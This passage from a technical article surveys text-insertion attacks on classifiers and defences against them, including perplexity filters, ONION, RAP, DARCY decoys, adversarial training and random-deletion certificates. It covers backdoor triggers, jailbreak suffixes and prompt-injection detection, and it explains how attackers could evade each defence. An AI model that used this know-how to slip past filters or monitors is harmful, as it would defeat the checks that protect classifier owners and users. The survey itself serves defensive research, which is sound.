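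*Someone Hid It* (2026) reports a similar result for an attack on document search. The attack raised the perplexity of every document it changed, but never above the highest perplexity among roughly 50,000 clean documents, and most of the changed documents stayed below the hundredth highest.

The IMDB threshold is stricter, and Roa and colleagues write that all the paraphrasing patches by Llama 2 and Neural Chat for negative reviews would pass it. But they report only averages, and an average below the threshold doesn't show that every patch is below it. With Neural Chat and a token threshold of 0.005, the attack succeeded on 227 negative reviews, and those patches had an average perplexity of 187. Since perplexity can't be lower than 1, as many as 35 of them could have exceeded 1,184:

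$$\frac{227 \times (187.1 - 1)}{1{,}184 - 1} \approx 35.7$$

With 20 candidates per token, the average was 407, and up to 146 of the 426 successful patches could have exceeded the threshold. The true numbers may be much lower, but determining them would require knowing the share of patches above the threshold.

The comparison also makes the filter look stronger than it is. Roa and colleagues measured each patch alone, but the threshold comes from whole reviews, and a whole-text filter would score the review and the patch together. Their most garbled version produced patches for positive reviews with an average perplexity of about 3 million. Adding a 50-token patch with that perplexity to a 220-token review with a perplexity of 40 gives a combined perplexity of about 321, well below the threshold of 1,184. A whole-text filter with this threshold would let through text that any reader would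 recognise as nonsense.

### Readable insertions and newer detectors

A better threshold doesn't help much if the added text is as predictable as ordinary writing. Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on the perplexity and length of each prompt. Length helped because the gibberish suffixes made prompts long, while many harmless prompts with high perplexity were short. On the test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

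*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, in tests on Google's Gemini models, a perplexity filter worked extremely well on unreadable instructions hidden in emails but poorly on readable ones.

Some recent detectors look for a change within the text instead of a high overall value. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, track entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token. They first measure normal entropy on the developer's fixed instructions. For each token of the user's text, a running total then goes up if entropy is higher than normal and down if it is lower, but never below zero. A standard form of this calculation is

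$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

where $z_t$ is the standardised entropy at token $t$ and $k$ is a small allowance for normal variation. With $k = 0.5$, a single spike of 3 followed by a value of −2 raises the total to 2.5 and then returns it to zero. Six values of 1 in a row raise it to 3. An alarm set at 3 would therefore ignore the isolated spike and respond to the sustained shift.

This is a sensible way to look for the boundary between a host and a patch, but the detector was built for jailbreaks. A film review can become less predictable halfway through because the reviewer changes the subject. A patch that paraphrases the review might lower entropy, since the review already gives the language model that content as context.

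### Removing words that don't fit

ONION tries to delete the suspicious words so that the classifier never receives them. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, designed it against backdoor triggers, the phrases that an attacker has trained a classifier to obey. It gives each word a suspicion score equal to the drop in perplexity when that word is deleted:

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

Here $p_0$ is the perplexity of the full text and $p_i$ is its perplexity without word $i$. In the sentence "I really love cf this 3D movie", the trigger is "cf". Suppose the sentence has a perplexity of 400, which falls to 90 without "cf" and rises to 450 without "love". The scores for "cf" and "love" are then 310 and −50, so a threshold of 100 would remove "cf" but keep "love".

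In film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, ONION found 76% of the trigger words. Of the words it removed from those reviews, 44% were not triggers. It also removed an average of 0.63 words from each clean review, although 71% of clean reviews lost none. These mistaken removals lowered accuracy on clean texts by only about one percentage point on average across all the experiments.

Fluent sentences are much harder for this method to detect. Deleting any one word from "We saw it on Tuesday" makes the sentence less natural, so no word gets a high score. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested ONION with a natural sentence as the backdoor trigger and thresholds that allowed about 1% false alarms. ONION missed between 94% and 100% of the attacked texts on five datasets.

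ONION did better in Qi and colleagues' own tests, cutting the success rate of a sentence trigger by 22 to 63 percentage points. They had set the threshold as low as they could without hurting accuracy, which probably let ONION delete more words than a limit of 1% false alarms would. Newer backdoors also differ widely in how well they survive ONION. In tests on news articles in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), one attack still succeeded on 26% to 50% of texts after ONION cleaned them, and two others on 98% to 100%.

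ONION might do better against gibberish patches than these backdoor results suggest. The optimised suffixes in *FlipJev* mostly stopped working when someone removed or replaced a single word, so ONION wouldn't have to find every word of such a patch. It has few out-of-place words to detect in a fluent, input-specific patch, because each word suits its neighbours and the words about the film's plot or actors also suit the host.

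### Testing the effect on the classifier

Yang and colleagues' method, RAP, tests how a text affects the classifier, not how fluent the text is. The classifier's owner picks a rare word and adjusts its embedding so that adding the word to a clean text noticeably lowers the probability of the label the owner wants to protect. If the text contains a backdoor trigger, adding the word barely changes that probability because the trigger's effect on the classifier is so strong.

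Suppose the protected label is "positive". Adding the rare word to a clean positive review lowers the probability of that label from 0.95 to 0.80. Adding it to a negative review that contains a backdoor trigger lowers the probability only from 0.99 to 0.98. If the owner requires a drop of at least 0.1, the second review is flagged.

The table gives the percentage of attacked texts that each method missed at roughly 1% false alarms:

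| Dataset | ONION, rare word | ONION, sentence | RAP, rare word | RAP, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment) | 7.7 | 99.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 3.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Amazon (sentiment) | 4.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Twitter (toxicity) | 52.2 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jigsaw (toxicity) | 27.7 | 98.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

ONION has higher miss rates for rare words on the toxicity datasets because offensive words are also improbable. It sometimes deletes the insult along with the trigger, and the classifier then labels the comment harmless.

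RAP shows that even a perfectly natural sentence can be detected by its effect on the classifier. It probably wouldn't catch a text patch, however, because it looks for a label that is unusually hard to change, and that stability comes from backdoor training. Text patches don't rely on such training, and the *FlipJev* suffixes were easy to disrupt. Adding RAP's extra word would affect the classifier's decision on a patched text about as much as on a clean text, or more. Flagging unusually fragile decisions instead would also catch genuine reviews with mixed opinions, whose labels are easy to change.

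### Decoys for universal triggers

DARCY is a honeypot: it plants weaknesses in the classifier for attackers to find. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, designed it against universal triggers of the kind that Wallace and colleagues found. Two of the three had also worked on MALCOM. The method has three steps:

1. A program chooses decoy words for each label. In one example, the decoy for "positive" is "queen gambit".
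2. The owner adds the decoy to some negative training reviews, labels them "positive", and trains the classifier on these together with the normal data.
3. A second network learns to recognise the classifier's internal response to the decoys.

The decoy is in effect a backdoor that the owner installs on purpose. An attacker's gradient search for words that strongly push reviews towards "positive" tends to find the decoy or words with a similar effect. A second network then flags the resulting trigger when someone uses it.

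Against attackers who didn't know about the decoys, DARCY detected up to 99% of attacked texts with false alarms below 2% in most cases. A harder test used attackers who skipped the 20 strongest candidates at each step of the search. These are the results for a BERT classifier, in percent:

| Dataset | Detected, one decoy per label | Detected, five decoys per label | False alarms, five decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
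| MR (film reviews) | 50.7 | 85.3 | 4.0 |
| Subj (subjectivity) | 41.0 | 100.0 | 6.2 |
| SST (film reviews) | 1.6 | 89.4 | 1.6 |
| AG News (topics) | 40.7 | 94.0 | 0.1 |

The search can easily miss a single decoy, but five cover many more of the places where it could end. A simpler defence did nearly as well. The researchers attacked their own classifier and trained a detector on the triggers they found. This detector caught 95.2% of attacks on MR, more than DARCY did, and between 82.5% and 94.0% on the other three datasets.

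DARCY's detection rate fell sharply, regardless of the number of decoys, when the attacker had access to the second network and could search for triggers that it didn't detect. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) also presents triggers designed to evade DARCY.

Le and colleagues built DARCY only for universal triggers, and an input-specific patch would often avoid its decoys. The film-review attack chooses from words to which a language model assigns a high probability in context, and a decoy such as "queen gambit" is unlikely in most reviews. If a decoy were shortlisted, the attack would probably select it because it raises the classifier's loss so much. Common words would therefore make better decoys against this attack, but they would also occur in many clean reviews and could cause false alarms.

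### What readers notice

Whether readers notice a patch depends heavily on what researchers ask them. Le and colleagues added a three-token universal trigger to the end of news articles. They asked 78 people to spend at least a minute reading an article and rate its readability from 1 to 10. With the trigger, the average rating rose from 7.5 to 7.8 for 50-word articles, fell from 8.2 to 7.5 for 100-word articles, stayed at 7.4 for 250-word articles, and fell from 7.4 to 7.0 for 500-word articles.

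These ratings don't show that people overlooked the trigger, because nobody asked them whether anything was out of place. Someone who noticed three strange words at the end of a 500-word article could still call it readable. Rating the whole article dilutes the trigger's effect, just as measuring perplexity over the whole text does.

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more direct test, though its attacks were meant to raise the score a language model gave an answer, not to change a text classifier's decision. Sixteen annotators with relevant expertise, who knew which attacks were possible, judged whether each answer had been attacked. They identified 95% to 100% of the answers with formulaic insertions. When a preamble instead steered how a model wrote the entire answer, they flagged 14% of the answers, compared with 12% of unattacked answers.

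Those annotators had been warned and knew what to look for. The students in Liang and colleagues' study also looked for suspicious places, but missed nearly all the changes. The attacks also differ, because a stock phrase is easy to recognise once a reader knows it, whereas Liang and colleagues wrote their changes by hand for each text. A fluent patch about the host's subject is more like the handmade changes, but its repetition or unfinished last sentence could still attract attention.

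Other ratings measured different things. Song and colleagues' raters compared how natural triggers were, which doesn't show whether a reader would notice one in a review. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested word-level changes, not inserted passages. The annotators in *JevOut* did judge whether fluent additions were natural, but in a combined check that also covered the correct answer.

A direct test of the film-review patches would give readers a mix of attacked reviews, untouched reviews and reviews with a control insertion. Readers would mark any passage that seemed out of place, without knowing how many reviews contained an insertion. The control insertions are needed because readers may notice any added sentence, and the untouched reviews would show how often they mark the reviewer's own words.

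How much human detection matters also depends on when people read the text. Jain and colleagues argue that nobody checks most inputs to a language model, so an attacker gains little by hiding a suffix from people. The same is true of a spam filter that blocks messages before anyone opens them. People read a published review after the classifier has processed it, and they can report a patch that every automatic filter missed.

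## Training and guarantees against inserted text

Besides trying to filter out patched texts, a classifier's owner can change the classifier itself to stop patches from changing the label. Adversarial training does this by training the classifier on examples of attacked texts. Certified robustness instead uses a proof that the label will not change, but the proof only covers patches up to a stated size.

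### Training on attacked texts

Ordinary training only lowers the loss on clean texts. Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep it low even with the worst patch the trainer can find:

$$\min_\theta\; \underset{(x,\,y)}{\text{average}}\Big[\max_{p}\; -\ln P_\theta(y \mid x \oplus_i p)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the patch that most increases the classifier's loss, and the outer minimization trains the classifier to reduce that loss. Nobody can try every possible patch, so in practice a search approximates the maximum, and the classifier learns to resist the patches the search finds.

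Arockiaraj and colleagues used their gradient search for three-word triggers. They alternated between attack and training 100 times, which took about two hours. In each round, the search found new triggers for the current classifier, and a program put triggers in front of training reviews without changing the labels. The classifier then trained on these reviews for up to five passes. The attack tried to change negative reviews to positive:

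| Reviews used for the extra training | Accuracy without a trigger | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (the undefended classifier) | 0.825 | 0.030 |
| Originals, plus triggers on 60% of them | 0.787 | 0.329 |
| Originals, plus triggers on all of them | 0.780 | 0.329 |
| Only reviews with triggers | 0.839 | 0.488 |

The abstract gives the improvement as from 0.12 to 0.48, but the results table gives it as from 0.03 to 0.49. The 0.12 matches the separate experiment with fluent triggers, whose classifier was more accurate to begin with, so 0.03 is the right figure for comparison.

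The attack's success rate fell from about 96% to 42%, a large improvement. However, the defended classifier still did no better than a coin flip on negative reviews under attack.

The accuracies all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 428 negative reviews, so the apparent gain without a trigger, from 0.825 to 0.839, is only six reviews. The lack of a figure for positive reviews is a more serious problem, because a classifier that had just become more inclined to answer "negative" would improve in both columns. The triggers were also always at the start, so the classifier may have learned to discount the opening words of a review. Placing triggers in other positions would test this.

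### Whether the protection carries over

In *AdvExpander*, training on one attack hardly helped against another. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2024) report the same pattern in *CR-UTP* for a classifier trained to resist TrojLLM, an attack that finds universal triggers by reinforcement learning. The training lowered TrojLLM's success rate from 91.9% to 80.7%, but TextFooler's only from 92.3% to 91.1%.

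The most systematic comparison covers models that score texts instead of labelling them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained three kinds:

- A retriever, based on BERT, searches a large collection for passages relevant to a query.
- A reranker, based on Qwen3-0.6B, reads the query together with each retrieved passage and puts the passages in order.
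- A reward model, based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, rates a chat model's answers.

The sentence-insertion test adds an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages to a relevant passage or a good answer. A program puts the sentence at the start, middle or end, or a language model works it into the text. The attack succeeds if the score goes up at all. An unrelated sentence can't make a passage more relevant, so the test avoids most of the doubt that sentiment attacks raise about whether the inserted text changes the correct label.

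To train against insertion, the researchers added a penalty for any rise in the score. If $s(x)$ is the score of the clean text and $s(x')$ the score with the sentence added, the penalty is proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

A rise from 2.0 to 2.3 adds 0.09 times a chosen weight to the loss, while a fall to 1.8 adds nothing. The test used sentences that were not in the training data.

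The table gives the success rate of sentence insertion in percent, except in the last three columns, which give the average number of steps a gradient-guided search needed to promote a bad text by swapping tokens. Failed searches count as 512 steps, the maximum, so higher numbers in these columns mean a more robust model.

| Trained against | Insertion, retriever | Insertion, reranker | Insertion, reward model | Swaps, retriever | Swaps, reranker | Swaps, reward model |
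|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.2 | 21.1 | 2.33 | 16 | 62 | 94 |
| Simple character and word edits | 29.5 | 23.0 | 1.79 | 20 | 106 | 176 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 30.2 | 21.8 | 2.04 | 18 | 178 | 258 |
| Small shifts of the embeddings | 28.2 | 20.1 | 1.99 | 17 | 76 | 123 |
| Inserted text | 10.2 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 16 | 52 | 142 |
| All four | 10.4 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 24 | 151 | 272 |

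Only training on inserted text gave much protection against insertion. Training against token swaps, the usual choice in earlier work, left the retriever and reranker almost as easy to mislead with an added sentence as before. Insertion training made the reward model harder to attack with swaps but made the reranker slightly easier to attack that way. Training on all four attacks gave the best overall protection, and the models' average performance on ordinary tasks changed by less than one point.

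Nobody searched for the most harmful sentence, though. The reranker's 0.20% is the chance that a randomly chosen sentence raises the score. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 sentences would succeed about 18% of the time. The results show that the trained models are much better at ignoring ordinary stray sentences, but not that they resist a sentence written to mislead them.

A larger model is not necessarily safer. In a test of three reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, none known to have had adversarial training, sentence insertion succeeded more often as model size increased.

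### A guarantee from deleting words at random

Adversarial training can't rule out a patch that the search missed. A simple way to get a guarantee is to delete most of the words at random and see what the classifier makes of the rest. The procedure is known as randomized smoothing:

1. Make many copies of the text. In each copy, delete every word independently with probability $q$.
2. Classify each copy.
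3. Output the label with the most votes.

Suppose there are two labels and $P$ is the share of copies of the clean host that receive the correct one. An attacker then inserts a patch of $m$ words. The probability that a copy loses all of them is $q^m$. The host words in such a copy have gone through the same random deletion as before, so these copies vote for the correct label with the same share $P$ as copies of the clean host. In the worst case, every copy that still contains a patch word votes for the wrong label. The correct label's share is therefore at least $P \times q^m$, and it wins if

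$$P\,q^m > \tfrac12 \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad m < \frac{\ln(2P)}{-\ln q}$$

With $q = 0.9$, $P = 0.9$ and a three-word patch, the share is at least $0.9 \times 0.729 = 0.66$, so the label can't change, no matter which three words the attacker chooses or where the attacker inserts them.

With $q = 0.95$ and a unanimous clean vote, the guarantee covers at most 13 words, since $0.95^{13} = 0.513$ and $0.95^{14} = 0.488$. It covers 11 words if $P$ is 0.9 and 9 if $P$ is 0.8.

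### How much of the review is left

A longer guarantee requires a higher $q$, which leaves less of the text to classify. For a 220-word review and a unanimous vote:

| Patch length (words) | q must exceed | Average words left in a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 110 |
| 5 | 0.871 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 15 |
| 25 | 0.973 | 6 |
| 50 | 0.986 | 3 |

Three random words from a film review might be "the", "plot" and "of". About 5% of the copies would contain no words, and the classifier has to give all of these empty copies the same label regardless of the review, so at least one of the two labels can never receive a unanimous vote.

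A rough model shows what limits the method. Suppose that $k$ words of the review reveal its sentiment. The classifier is right about any copy that keeps at least one of these words and guesses on the rest. A copy loses all $k$ words with probability $q^k$, so

$$P = 1 - \tfrac12\, q^k$$

With $k = 15$ and $q = 0.95$, $P$ is about 0.77 and the guarantee covers 8 words instead of 13. Raising $q$ to 0.986 lowers $P$ to 0.59 but extends the guarantee to 12 words. No value of $q$ extends it to 15, because for $m = k$ the condition becomes $q^k(2 - q^k) > 1$, and the left side equals $1 - (1 - q^k)^2$, which is never above 1. In this model, the guarantee therefore covers only patches with fewer words than the host has revealing words. For example, a guarantee against a 50-word patch would require a review with more than 50 revealing words.

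Guarantees are more promising for long documents with short patches. When $m$ is large, the average number of words left in a copy is about $0.69\,n/m$ for a host of $n$ words, so it depends on the length of the patch relative to the host. For a suffix 0.5% as long as its host, like those that *FlipJev* describes for full papers, a guarantee would leave about 140 tokens on average, which may well be enough to recognise a computer science paper.

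### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation assumes that the attacker only adds words. If the attacker also deletes or replaces words in the host, a copy without the patch no longer has the same distribution as a copy of the clean text, and the calculation changes. The classifier must also delete words before it truncates the text to the maximum input length. Otherwise, a patch at the beginning could push the end of the review out of the input, and removing the patch afterwards wouldn't restore that text.

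A 220-word review has $2^{220}$ possible copies, too many to classify, so the classifier's owner has to estimate $P$ from a sample and use a lower bound. If all of 1,000 sampled copies vote for the correct label, the 95% lower bound on $P$ is 0.997, and the guarantee at $q = 0.95$ still covers 13 words. If only 100 copies are sampled and all vote correctly, the bound is 0.970 and the guarantee drops to 12 words. Both guarantees hold with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

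In use, the owner receives a text that may already contain a patch and can't measure the vote on the clean host. The same reasoning works backwards. Let $P'$ be the winning label's share on the text as received. If an attacker added $m$ words, the original had the same label as long as

$$q^m > 2\,(1 - P')$$

At $q = 0.95$ and $P' = 0.9$, this holds for patches of up to 31 words. A lopsided vote is therefore good evidence that no short patch changed the outcome.

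A guarantee that the label stays the same is useful only if the label should stay the same. A classifier certified against eight inserted words would have to keep its label when the eight words "What a wonderful film, I loved every minute" are added to the end of a lukewarm review, even if the reviewer wrote them sincerely. This suits an owner who suspects tampering and wants the host author's opinion, but it can force a wrong label when the whole text counts. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about word substitution. "He likes cat" is one word away from "He hates cat", so a classifier that gives both the same label must be wrong about one.

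### Published certificates

*RS-Del* gives a more general form of the random-deletion guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove that random deletion alone also protects against substitutions, deletions and mixtures of edits, though the guarantee can cover fewer edits. At $q = 0.95$ and $P = 0.9$, it covers up to 11 edits if all are insertions, but only 9 if they can be of any kind.

They tested the method on malware detection, where the input is a program file and the unit of deletion is a byte. The undefended detector had an accuracy of 98.9%. These are the results on the first of two datasets:

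| Share of bytes deleted (%) | Accuracy on clean files (%) | Median certified edits (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 97.1 | 6 |
| 95 | 97.8 | 13 |
| 97 | 97.4 | 22 |
| 99 | 98.1 | 68 |
| 99.5 | 96.5 | 137 |
| 99.9 | 83.7 | 688 |

At deletion rates up to 99%, the medians equal the maximum the formula allows, so the classifier gave nearly all copies of a typical file the same label. Accuracy fell more on the second dataset, where deleting 99% of the bytes reduced it from 98.9% to 86.9%.

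These results provide little evidence about reviews because program files are much longer. The 137 certified bytes were about 0.06% of a typical file, and the same fraction of a 220-word review is about an eighth of a word. The detector could discard 99.5% of a file and still have over a thousand bytes left.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, certify ordinary text classifiers against insertion, but measure the attack differently. Their method shuffles the words and adds random noise to the embeddings, then takes a vote. For two labels, the vote stays the same if the embeddings move by less than

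$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(P)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 1$ and $P = 0.9$, the limit is 1.28. A separate limit applies to how far words change position.

The method limits the total embedding distance, not the number of inserted words. It keeps the input at a fixed length, so each inserted word replaces a word or blank at the end, and the distance between the two counts towards the limit. Zhang and colleagues estimate that with BERT, a limit of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions drawn from the five nearest words in the embedding space and 11% of those drawn from the fifty nearest. These estimates don't account for an attacker who can insert any word.

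With the weakest noise, 93.6% of AG News texts, 94.4% of Amazon reviews and 90.8% of IMDB reviews were both labelled correctly by the BERT classifier and certified against insertion. These shares were all within one percentage point of the undefended accuracy. With the strongest noise, they were 91.2%, 89.0% and 84.0%. But the results table gives no minimum distance for these figures, and Zhang and colleagues show elsewhere that the share falls as the required distance grows. The percentages therefore don't establish protection against an inserted sentence of any particular length.

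CR-UTP is designed for universal triggers. It replaces 70% of the words with a blank symbol and takes a vote, using five prompts selected to work well on heavily masked text. Lou and colleagues assume that a trigger works if even one of its tokens survives, so the probability of masking the whole trigger must exceed one half. This is the deletion condition with $P = 1$. At 70% masking, the condition holds for one-token triggers but fails for two-token triggers, since $0.7^2 = 0.49$, and so it also fails for the three-word triggers of Wallace and colleagues.

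In practice, the defence reduced the success rate of those triggers from 96.9% to 50.6% on SST film reviews with a RoBERTa classifier, while accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92.5% to 85.5%. Against TrojLLM, the success rate fell from 94.5% to 18.8% on AG News and from 87.9% to 20.1% on Yelp, while clean accuracy fell by about 5 and 10 points respectively. These results cover particular attacks, and the main results give no certified lengths, even though the paper presents the method as a certified defence.

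The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Task | Guarantee against insertion | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-Del, 99.5% deletion | Malware files | 137 bytes (median) | 98.9% to 96.5% |
| Text-CRS, strongest noise | IMDB reviews, BERT | A distance between embeddings, with no word count | 91.5% undefended, 84.0% correct and certified |
| CR-UTP, 70% masking | SST reviews, RoBERTa | One token, by its own condition | 92.5% to 85.5% |

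All three go further than the substitution certificates tested in *AdvExpander*, but none guarantees that a film-review classifier's label will stay the same when an arbitrary sentence is added to the review.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may still fail against new ones designed to defeat it. Huang and colleagues note that researchers broke six of nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference months before it began, and thirteen other defences soon afterwards. The researchers had studied how each defence worked and adapted their search for attacks accordingly.

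An attacker who knows that a classifier is defended by perplexity filters, label aliases or adversarial training has an obvious way to respond. For adversarial training, it is to run a new search on the retrained classifier. Arockiaraj and colleagues generated new triggers after every round of training, so their modest result is more credible than high accuracy on old triggers would be.

Random deletion also changes what the attacker should look for. A patch that needs every word in place, as most of the *FlipJev* suffixes did, will rarely survive. An informed attacker would instead search for a patch that works in fragments, by maximising the average loss over random deletions $d$:

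$$\max_p\; \underset{d}{\text{average}}\big[-\ln P(y \mid d(x \oplus_i p))\big]$$

Brown and colleagues did the same for their sticker by averaging over positions and rotations. The result might be a string of words that each make the wrong label more likely, like "bad bad bad". Huang and colleagues adapted the gradient-based attacks in their tests to the voting procedure. Their defence had the lowest attack success rate for four of six published attacks, including some that changed far more bytes than the certificate covers.

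The insertion attacks in *Text-CRS* were an easier test because they were not optimised against the defence. *Text-CRS* tested the defended classifier on texts that had fooled an undefended one, and it correctly classified and certified 77% of those made with BAE's insertions. This figure probably overstates how well the defence would hold up against an attacker who optimised insertions against it.

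A test of a defence must also give the attacker enough attempts. Simple character and word edits took an average of 63 steps to fool the undefended retriever of Tamber and colleagues, and 161 steps after it was trained against such edits. With up to 512 steps allowed, the training reduced the attack's success rate only from 99.7% to 94.8%. Tamber and colleagues found that a smaller search, limited to 128 steps, made the training look much more effective than it was. This error is especially likely with voting defences because they require so many runs of the classifier. If each decision takes a vote over 1,000 copies of the text, a patch search that needs 1,000 decisions requires a million runs, and an evaluator may give up before a determined attacker would.

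Huang and colleagues' certificate holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the classifier, the deletion procedure and its source of randomness. No patch within the certified length can change the classifier's decision, apart from the small chance that the vote estimate was wrong. But the attacker also knows the certified length and can write 14 words if the guarantee covers 13, so an evaluation should include patches longer than the certificate covers.
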